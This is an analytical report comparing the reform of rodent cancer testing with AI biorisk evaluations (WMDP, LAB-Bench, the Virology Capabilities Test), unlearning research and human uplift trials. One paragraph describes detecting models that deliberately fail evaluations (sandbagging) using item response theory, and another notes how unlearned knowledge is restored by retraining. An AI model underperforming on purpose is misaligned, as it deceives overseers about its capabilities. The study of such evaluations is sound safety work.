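If the evidence shows that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the company can propose skipping the rat study. If the risk is uncertain, the guideline still recommends the study. It now treats unexplained changes in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible warning, a sign that everyone had overlooked in the heart drug.

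Drugs with a new kind of target need additional evidence. In one such case from the trial, rats given the drug for six months at 54 times patients' exposure had shown no abnormal growth. For other drugs, companies could often rely on earlier two-year studies of similar drugs, so the new method uses results from the old one. As companies run fewer two-year studies, later drugs will have fewer such precedents.

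The old test also keeps some advantages. Companies must consult the regulator before skipping the rat study, but not before running it. Most still need a mouse study, preferably the six-month version. Vahle and colleagues, who represented the industry in the ICH group, welcome the move away from a "check the box" approach but expect companies and regulators to be cautious at first.

### Why the forecasts persuaded regulators

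A regulator in the 1990s could agree that rat tumours were a poor guide to human cancer and still require the test, because critics had no tested replacement. Nobody could wait decades to see which drugs caused cancer in patients. With the ICH trial, regulators could find out within a few years whether experts could predict the rat results and whether those results would change the assessment of the drug.

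Because the predictions were already on file, nobody could adjust them afterwards. In a retrospective analysis, researchers could have added "enlarged uterus" to the list of warning signs and reported a better score. The missed uterine cancer counted against the new method, but it made the trial more credible and gave ICH a specific fault to correct.

The trial also let everyone keep the old measure while trying the new one, as with the bilingual option in the worked example. Companies were already paying for the rat studies, so joining only required them to write an extra document, and a wrong forecast put no patient at greater risk. The regulators made the judgements themselves, using confidential data from real drugs, and learned where they disagreed with one another.

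It also helped that ICH did not require every forecast to match the rat results, whereas developers of eye tests had to reproduce the results of an unreliable rabbit test. Most forecasts of rat tumours in the ICH trial failed, but regulators could still accept that the rat study was unnecessary because neither result would have changed their view of the human risk. This standard is more sensible, but it depends on the regulators' judgement, and the trial did not follow patients to check that judgement.

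Earlier criticism contributed by producing the warning signs that companies used in their forecasts. The cost of the studies and the number of animals gave both sides another reason to change. But the FDA's 2013 notice is good evidence that the forecasts were decisive. The agency cited four sets of retrospective data that supported the change, but still called a prospective evaluation necessary to justify revising the guideline.

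### US plans for less animal testing

Regulators have since agreed more often. By 2024, at least two agencies had reviewed each of 22 cases and independently reached the same conclusion in 20, according to Todd Bourcier, who led the report on the trial. He is quoted in *Insights from the experts*, from Lhasa Limited, which sells software for preparing these assessments. The trial's 28 out of 45 is not directly comparable, because up to five agencies had to agree. The FDA has also agreed to drop some mouse studies, for drugs it already considered likely to cause cancer in people.

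In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drugs. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that a group of experts found the roadmap had already had an effect after a year, but expected difficulties with international harmonisation. These difficulties matter a great deal for a two-year study, because a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide has to run the study if even one major regulator requires it.

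The FDA's current policy on cancer testing mostly restates earlier rules. *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists where companies can use fewer animals, and says that a weight-of-evidence assessment may replace the two-year rat study and a six-month mouse study may replace the two-year mouse study. ICH already allowed both substitutions. Drugs for short-term use and many treatments for advanced cancer generally need no rodent cancer study.

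On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule removes wording that could suggest only animal data are acceptable. It does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence, so a company that wants to skip the rat study still has to make the same case as before.

The EPA has a more ambitious goal of ending animal testing by 2035, which the first Trump administration announced and the agency revived in January 2026. In June the EPA added more than two dozen methods to its list of alternatives, the first additions in five years (Borst, 2026, *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing*). In August it issued guidance on calculating the acute toxicity of pesticide mixtures from their ingredients, and documents on using human cells to test how surfactants affect the airways (Jabeen Akhtar, 2026,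 *New US EPA documents released on use of the GHS Mixtures Equation*). None of these steps removes the two-year cancer studies from the standard requirements for pesticides used on food, and ICH's guideline applies only to medicines.

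## WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test in AI safety reports

Companies that report whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot check their forecasts against later results, as drug regulators could with rat studies, so they usually start by giving the model an exam. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI developers for Epoch AI and found that the three most common exams were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). WMDP is also the usual score in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, where it is closer to being locked in than in the companies' safety reports.

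### What the tests ask

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and many universities built it, at a cost of more than $200,000. Its biology part has 1,273 questions and its chemistry part 408, each with four possible answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that companies kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, so other researchers had no common way to measure such knowledge or to try removing it.

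A public exam on dangerous knowledge could itself teach something dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP questions about neighbouring topics and held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for somewhat more sensitive facts. Li and colleagues warned from the start that although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into steps that work.

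The research lab FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether models could be useful assistants to biologists, not to study weapons. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure and planning work with DNA. In one part, ProtocolQA, the question writers put an error into a published laboratory procedure and ask which step needs to change. Ho and Berg doubt that much can be learned about misuse from ProtocolQA, because the errors are artificial and anyone can look up the correct version.

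The VCT, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, is closer to the problem. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test's 322 questions describe a virology experiment, often with a picture, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The question writers aimed to test practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

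That figure looks very low partly because of the format. In a multiple-response question, the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement and no incorrect one. For example, a question might describe bread yeast that has stopped growing and list five possible causes. Someone who judges each cause correctly 75% of the time gets all five right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵), while pure guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for a private biology test that Meta wrote in two formats. Four models scored between 70% and 77% on the questions with one correct answer, but between 29% and 42% on those with several. The two sets contained different questions, so the format may not account for the whole gap. Still, the difference in format means that a VCT score of 40% can't be compared directly with a WMDP score of 80%.

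### Which companies report them

Ho and Berg's June 2025 review found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about such tests. The three exams were therefore a default only among companies that reported any tests.

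Those companies had a good reason to use the public question sets. Ho and Berg describe them as the only type of test that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between developers, which is the same advantage BLEU had. Most other tests were private, and the reports often left out how the company had graded the answers or what the highest possible score was, so Ho and Berg could rarely tell how one company's model would do on another company's test.

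According to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks by February 2026. Mueller and Donoughe help to run SecureBio, which licenses its tests to several developers, and a company can cite a test without publishing a score on it. But the claim is plausible, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry association. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, quotes this line as a reason for choosing the VCT, so its creators openly picked the test partly because others were using it.

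Meta used all three exams in the 2026 report on its Code World Model, a model for writing software. It also ran two newer SecureBio tests, one on molecular biology (MBCT) and one on human pathogens (HPCT), another public test and two private ones. Meta wanted to know whether releasing the model would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download, so it compared the new model with three of those:

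| | WMDP biology | VCT, text questions only | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 38.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 47.4 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Human experts | – | 22.0 | 33.0 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score the same on WMDP but differ by 13 points on the VCT, a gap that chance would not easily produce even with only 101 questions. A reader who saw only the WMDP column would miss this difference in practical knowledge.

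WMDP was still useful to Meta. Because it has so many questions, its margins of error are only about two points, and it clearly placed Code World Model below the other three models. The VCT, with margins of six to eight points, could not distinguish Code World Model from two of them. Meta could use an old test with little room for higher scores because its own model was not at the top, but such a test would be less useful to a company with a leading model.

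### WMDP as a score for forgetting

Li and colleagues built WMDP for a second purpose, *unlearning*, which means changing a finished model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Their method uses two collections of text, one of research papers on the topics to forget and one of ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first penalty pushes the model's internal activity on the research papers towards that of a novice. The second keeps its activity on the Wikipedia articles as it was, and α sets the balance between the two. Researchers then check whether the WMDP score has fallen towards 25%, the level of random guessing, and whether the score on MMLU, a general exam, has stayed where it was. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. However, its score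 on MMLU's introductory virology questions, which should have stayed about the same, also dropped sharply.

This procedure became standard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described WMDP's biology questions as widely used for testing safeguards. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still follows the original procedure closely. It tests a new unlearning method on Zephyr-7B and one smaller model, uses Wikipedia text to protect general knowledge, and reports WMDP scores against MMLU scores. The new method beats RMU, an older method, on both benchmarks. Researchers can make that comparison only because they all use much the same models, texts and benchmarks.

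WMDP remains useful for unlearning research even as the leading models improve. Unlearning researchers try to lower a model's score, and a model that starts at 65% has plenty of room to drop. A test that no longer separates the best models can still separate the small ones that academics use in experiments.

### Answers that need no biology

A more serious problem for unlearning research is that many WMDP questions can be answered correctly without subject knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right. Careful writers tend to qualify the correct answer and keep the wrong ones short, and a language model can learn this pattern from other exams.

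A small calculation shows how this distorts a score *s*. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*. Then

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With blind guessing, *g* is 0.25, and a score of 50% means that the model can answer a third of the questions without guessing. If it guesses by answer length and this works equally well on the questions it cannot answer, *g* is 0.46 and the same score means that it can answer only about 7%. At a score of 86%, the same change in *g* lowers the estimate only from 81% to 74%. Shortcuts therefore affect the estimate far more for the small models in unlearning experiments than for the large ones in safety reports.

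They also make a successful result harder to interpret. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3%, well below what a person with no knowledge of biology could get by choosing the longest answer. A model that had lost only the facts could still use cues in the options to guess, so it should score higher. The unlearning method may have disrupted how the model handles biological text in general, which would fit with its loss of introductory virology.

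O'Brien and colleagues tried two repairs. They showed three language models the answer options without the questions and dropped every question that the models could still get right, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also selected 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, and measured the probability a model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length. They used both versions to compare two kinds of safeguard. Filtering removes dangerous topics from the training data, and *circuit breaking* disrupts a trained model's processing of those topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version and filtering on the version without options.

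The choice of WMDP version matters more than the corrected labels did for ImageNet, where rescoring rarely changed which network was better. On WMDP, which safeguard scores best depends on the format, so a researcher who reports only the original score may recommend a different safeguard, and possibly the wrong one.

The same experiments weaken the more reassuring part of Li and colleagues' warning, that a low score probably means a harmless model. Models with filtered training data did badly on the exam but well on similar questions when given a passage containing the answer, and many models can now search the web. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text with no biology in it quickly restored it. So a low score is good evidence only about a model that nobody has retrained and that cannot look things up.

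### Which questions still carry information

Leading models pose the opposite problem, because they get nearly everything right. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, while the VCT was not. Laurent, Bou and colleagues, who made LAB-Bench, report in *LABBench2* (2026) that AI systems were near the top score or had overtaken people on several parts of the original test, although questions that require looking something up in a biological database remained hard. The four weaker models in Meta's report all scored below human experts on every part of LAB-Bench that it used, except the part on finding facts in papers when they could search a collection of papers.

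An average score cannot show which questions still separate models, so researchers have borrowed a method from the people who design exams for university applicants. *Item response theory* estimates a level of ability for every test-taker and two properties for every question. Its difficulty *b* is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination *a* describes how sharply the chance rises around that point. For a model with ability θ, the probability of a correct answer is

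P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information the question provides about the model's ability is then a² × P × (1 − P). Suppose *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. For a model with ability 0, P is 0.5 and the information is 1. For a much stronger model with ability 3, P is 0.998 and the information is about 0.01, so it would take about a hundred such questions to get as much information as one provides about the weaker model. The question itself is sound, but it is too easy to measure the stronger model well.

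Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this method to WMDP's biology questions and the answers of 29 models. Discrimination varied more than in any of the five other safety benchmarks they examined, so a few questions provided most of the information about how the models differed. When a program picked the most informative questions for each model in turn, 78 of the 1,273 were enough to reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.90. A random selection of 78 did almost as well, at 0.86, so the result reflects the test's repetitiveness as much as the method of selection.

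Spagliardi and colleagues caution that these properties depend on which models take the test. A question that every leading model answers correctly may still be very informative about a small model before and after unlearning, so an analysis of leading models alone does not justify deleting it from WMDP.

RAND, an American research institute, applied the method to a wider range of biology benchmarks in August 2026. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. But some still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. An overall score can easily hide this. Suppose all models solve 80% of a test's questions, and a new model raises the success rate on the remaining 20% from 30% to 60%. The overall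 score rises from 86% to 92%, which looks like a small gain on a test that models had almost mastered, even though the success rate has doubled on the only questions that can distinguish them.

A company could therefore keep using an old test if it reported the difficult questions separately. The weak point is the link to real risk, which depends on experts' judgement of what the difficult tasks represent. Item response theory can show which questions separate stronger models from weaker ones, but not whether the ability those questions all measure is the one an attacker would need.

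Easy questions are also still useful for detecting a model that does badly on purpose. If a strong model fails easy questions but passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is implausible, even if its total score looks ordinary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check caught 90% of the runs in which a model was instructed to fail in certain categories, and wrongly flagged one honest model in ten. It worked less well when a model got worse at everything, because the model then looked like a weaker one. The study covers eight benchmarks on refusals, truthfulness and harmful requests. It does not include biology exams, but the principle should carry over.

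### The VCT after models overtook the experts

The VCT has lasted longer than the other two exams. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o already matched the median virologist in the virologist's own field. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In early December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* put OpenAI's newest model at about 61%, nearly three times the experts' score.

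SecureBio had by then revised the exam to make shortcuts less effective. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the revision, VCT-v2, as it did on the original. If the questions in both versions are about equally hard, shortcuts contribute little to this model's score, which is a much better result than WMDP's. The figures exclude questions the model refused to answer and come from a version of the model with some safeguards off, so they reflect the model's knowledge rather than what a customer could get from it.

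The new score was about three points above that of GPT-6 Astra, the previous model. With 322 questions, a score of 61% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the difference is hard to distinguish from chance variation in which questions the test includes. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. The model may be no better at biology than its predecessor. Or the VCT may have few questions left that any model can answer as its writers expect, which would put its real ceiling well below 100%, as happened with several general exams. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the VCT might be stagnating without being saturated, but two models from one company are too few to tell.

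The VCT was most useful to companies deciding on safeguards while models still scored below the experts, because a low score was then a reason to think that a model could not help much. Now that models score above the experts, a rise from 58% to 61% hardly changes how risky a model seems. In 2025, Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make a weapon, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards because the tests could no longer rule out that possibility. The rodent test had a similar weakness for regulators who were very worried about missing a carcinogen.

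Higher scores are less informative than they could be because no one knows what they mean in practice. Mueller and Donoughe call this an open question and made it one of SecureBio's priorities for 2026. Cai notes that the VCT tests a single answer, not a long conversation or a series of actions. The VCT also cannot test whether a person could physically carry out the advice, which requires a trial with human participants.

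### Replacements and additions

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, replaces most of the multiple-choice questions with open ones, and often requires the model to find the right paper itself instead of giving it the relevant figure. It has more than 1,900 tasks, and the models that Laurent and colleagues tested scored 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, which leaves room to measure improvement again. The added difficulty does not make the test more relevant to weapons, because Laurent and colleagues designed it, like LAB-Bench, to measure usefulness to scientists.

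SecureBio and others have also moved to *agentic* tests, in which a model works through a task with software tools instead of answering a question. One SecureBio test asks a model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% on its tasks, in some cases exceeding the published results. In an earlier set of tests, SecureBio's staff tried some of the models' laboratory procedures in a real lab. These tasks are closer to a biologist's work than answering questions is, though there is still a gap between rebuilding an AI tool and causing harm.

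OpenAI has added tests of its own. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three that were new to the author:

- Bio-Probe asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have read the answers.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent methods for predictions in computational biology and grades their accuracy and their novelty separately.
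- A simulation by Sequitur Research asks it to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovery from its own mistakes.

OpenAI also asked two pandemic scientists to test whether the model could come up with new threats from open-ended prompts, and they found it weak at this. A multiple-choice exam could not have produced that finding. But outsiders cannot repeat any of these exercises, and 21 results is a very small sample. OpenAI describes the first two tests as exploratory and says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result in the simulation. The new tests probably come closer to measuring the capability they are meant to measure, but they do not allow the comparison between companies that made the old ones attractive.

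SecureBio may be able to offer both. In 2026, it opened a public dashboard with its scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested under the same conditions. The dashboard is meant partly to show when a test saturates. SecureBio can run old and new models on a new test, so the history does not have to start again, as it would for a company that only copies scores from other reports. SecureBio also earns money from its tests. Few measures in this history have had an owner of this kind, which Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind, with a reason to replace a product that is no longer useful before its customers leave. SecureBio's financial interest also gives it a reason to keep customers on its own tests.

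WMDP seems to be used less now in this part of the field. SecureBio helped build WMDP, but the knowledge tests it lists for GPT-6.2 Astra are the VCT, VCT-v2 and three of its own newer exams.

### Locked in, and for whom

The limits of these tests are all public, so the other three conditions for lock-in decide each case:

| Test and use | Default | Better alternative | Used because others use it |
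|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP in safety reports | In 2025, less clearly in 2026 | Yes | Little evidence |
| WMDP in unlearning research | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| LAB-Bench in safety reports | In 2025 | For some parts | Little evidence |
| VCT in safety reports | Yes | Not established | In part |

WMDP seems to have lost importance in safety reports rather than become locked in. Meta still published its score in 2026, but alongside seven other biology tests, several of them harder. Running a multiple-choice exam costs a company almost nothing, so it can easily report an old score as well as new ones, and in Meta's case the old score even helped. It would look more like lock-in if a company with a leading model relied on WMDP alone.

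LAB-Bench was never very well suited to measuring weapons risk. Its successor appeared only in 2026, so a company that still reports the old version a few months later has had little time to switch. OpenAI had already written its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA by 2024, which suggests that it did not feel bound to the original.

The VCT is the strongest default of the four. Companies use it in common, and outside trackers choose it for that reason, but its scores no longer settle the question that safety reports are supposed to answer. No rival has proved better. Agentic tests measure something else, OpenAI's new tests are small and private, and no one has yet shown that any of them predicts what a malicious person could achieve. VCT-v2 could easily replace the VCT, but it leads to the same conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra. Keeping the VCT is therefore reasonable for now, provided that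 nobody treats its scores as a measure of danger.

Unlearning research comes closest to meeting all four conditions. O'Brien and colleagues' two versions of the exam use the same questions, take almost no extra effort to run and can change which safeguard looks best. More than a year later, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported accuracy on the original benchmark, where its result could be compared with RMU's. The reasons for that choice can only be inferred, and a single paper cannot show what the whole field does. But researchers who want to compare methods could report both the original and repaired scores.

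## Trials that compare biology scores with what people can do

A model's high exam score is a sign of danger only if people can do more with the model than without it. Researchers can test this by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups achieve. Two teams published such comparisons in February 2026, using much the same models. One found no significant benefit in laboratory work, but the other found a large benefit in tasks done at a computer.

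### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and took a steadier heartbeat as a sign that the patient was safer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs in a preliminary phase, so the treatment worked by the accepted proxy. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

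The extra beats did predict death, but removing them did not prevent it. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Heart muscle | Patients | Patients with many extra beats | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly scarred | 1,000 | 800 | 12% |
| Lightly scarred | 1,000 | 200 | 2% |

Of the 1,000 patients with many extra beats, 100 die (96 with bad scars and 4 with light ones), compared with 40 of the 1,000 with few. A drug that stops every extra beat but does not heal the scars saves none of these 140 people. If it also causes a fatal heart rhythm in 3% of patients, about 60 more die. The real trial did not establish how the drugs killed people.

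*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, reports that a proxy usually predicts how individual patients will do but less often predicts whether a treatment will help them. One reason is that a treatment can affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the proxy.

Biology exams could mislead in the same way. Virologists who can answer difficult questions about experiments have usually spent years doing them, so a good score among virologists usually indicates practical skill. An AI model can give the same answers to a novice who lacks that practice.

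### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public test of whether such answers help in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which switched off their safety filters for the study.

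The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had five harmless tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool, and measuring genetic material. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

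The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Finally, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main outcome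 because they chose the analysis after seeing the data, but it uses far more of the data than the main outcome's comparison of four people with five.

So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had raised it to about 17%, they would have had about a one in four chance of missing the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means about as large as Hong and colleagues had expected.

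Most experts had expected one too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people before anyone knew the results. As in the drug regulators' trial of rat studies, nobody could adjust a prediction afterwards:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
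| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, made the closest forecasts. The virologists, who knew most about the work, overestimated novices the most. That ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it suggests that experts can forget how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner.

### A fourfold gain at the computer

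Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks people can do at a desk. The study, by Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

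Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as 4.16 times higher accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is somewhat more than three times as high. On the VCT, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' average. Novices with AI also beat the experts on human pathogens but not on molecular biology.

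The exception was a long virology task, in which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. They had all received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the benefit of AI, because novices no longer had to find the right source. The team also accidentally left a section out of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this result is less reliable than the others.

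The study has further weaknesses. Ten people are a small sample of the public, and some participants had experience testing language models. A few found exam questions online. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

More importantly, the study scored novices on the same kind of exam that developers already give to models. A novice who copies a model's answers gets the model's score, so a large gain is almost certain once models do much better than novices. On most of the tests with available data, the best model alone did better than the novices who used AI. The study can therefore show how much of a model's exam performance a novice can obtain, but not whether exam performance leads to practical ability.

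### Trials of written plans

In other trials, people write a plan and experts grade it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early examples. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a newer trial of this kind. The company wanted to know whether releasing its model Beam would add to the risk from models already available. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan a hazardous virology project on paper. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The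 difference between the averages therefore comes entirely from two Kimi users, who averaged about 33 points, and one Beam user, who scored about 4.

This is some evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is what Reflection needed to know. Without an internet-only group, the trial cannot show whether either model helps more than a search engine. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

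### Hands, questions and wrong advice

Hong's and Zhang's teams got such different results partly because the laboratory tasks required physical skill. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because video can show how to handle cells better than text can. The models' age does not explain the difference, since both teams gave participants models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

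Exams also don't test part of what a novice has to do. The expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed that something is wrong and described it in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice the problem, and may be unable to tell whether the model's answer makes sense. Some of Hong's participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped to diagnose a failed experiment. Better use of the models might have improved the results, but the data do not clearly support this. In the cell task, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

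The models made mistakes too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing suitable materials, a step that people can do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so the problem seemed to be manual skill.

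But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the original figure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at this step. The recount does not prove that the others would have succeeded with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that a good part of the failure came from planning, where newer models are most likely to help, rather than from the novices' bench work.

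### Four new models in eight weeks

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's leaders, reports that developers launched four new leading models during the laboratory trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, but a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

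Money was less of an obstacle to the trial than staff, since four people had to work on it for more than a year. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which are both exams. These figures slightly understate the trial's relative cost, because a company can run an existing exam on each new model for almost nothing, whereas a new trial needs new participants. But an exam loses much of its value once every model beats the experts.

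METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using exams to check models released in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could then strengthen the safeguards. This works only if the developer still controls the model, and a developer can't recall a model like Kimi K3 once people have downloaded it.

### Do the scores overstate the risk?

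In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the VCT than 94% of the virologists who took it, yet in Hong's trial, novices who could use o3 were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices who could not. Someone judging the danger by the exam alone would have expected a clear benefit, as most forecasters did. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, and nine raised it. The trial result is good evidence that exam scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner working alone.

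Other researchers read the same trial as a warning against complacency. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that people rely too much on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, to prevent misuse. It separates routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine techniques.

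The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or any AI, a task the organisers had expected to be much harder. But only one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks. Many of Jia and colleagues' examples of easy learning, such as biology students and school teams in engineering contests, are people with teachers or teammates to correct them. An AI model might provide some of that correction, but a new trial would have to show that it does.

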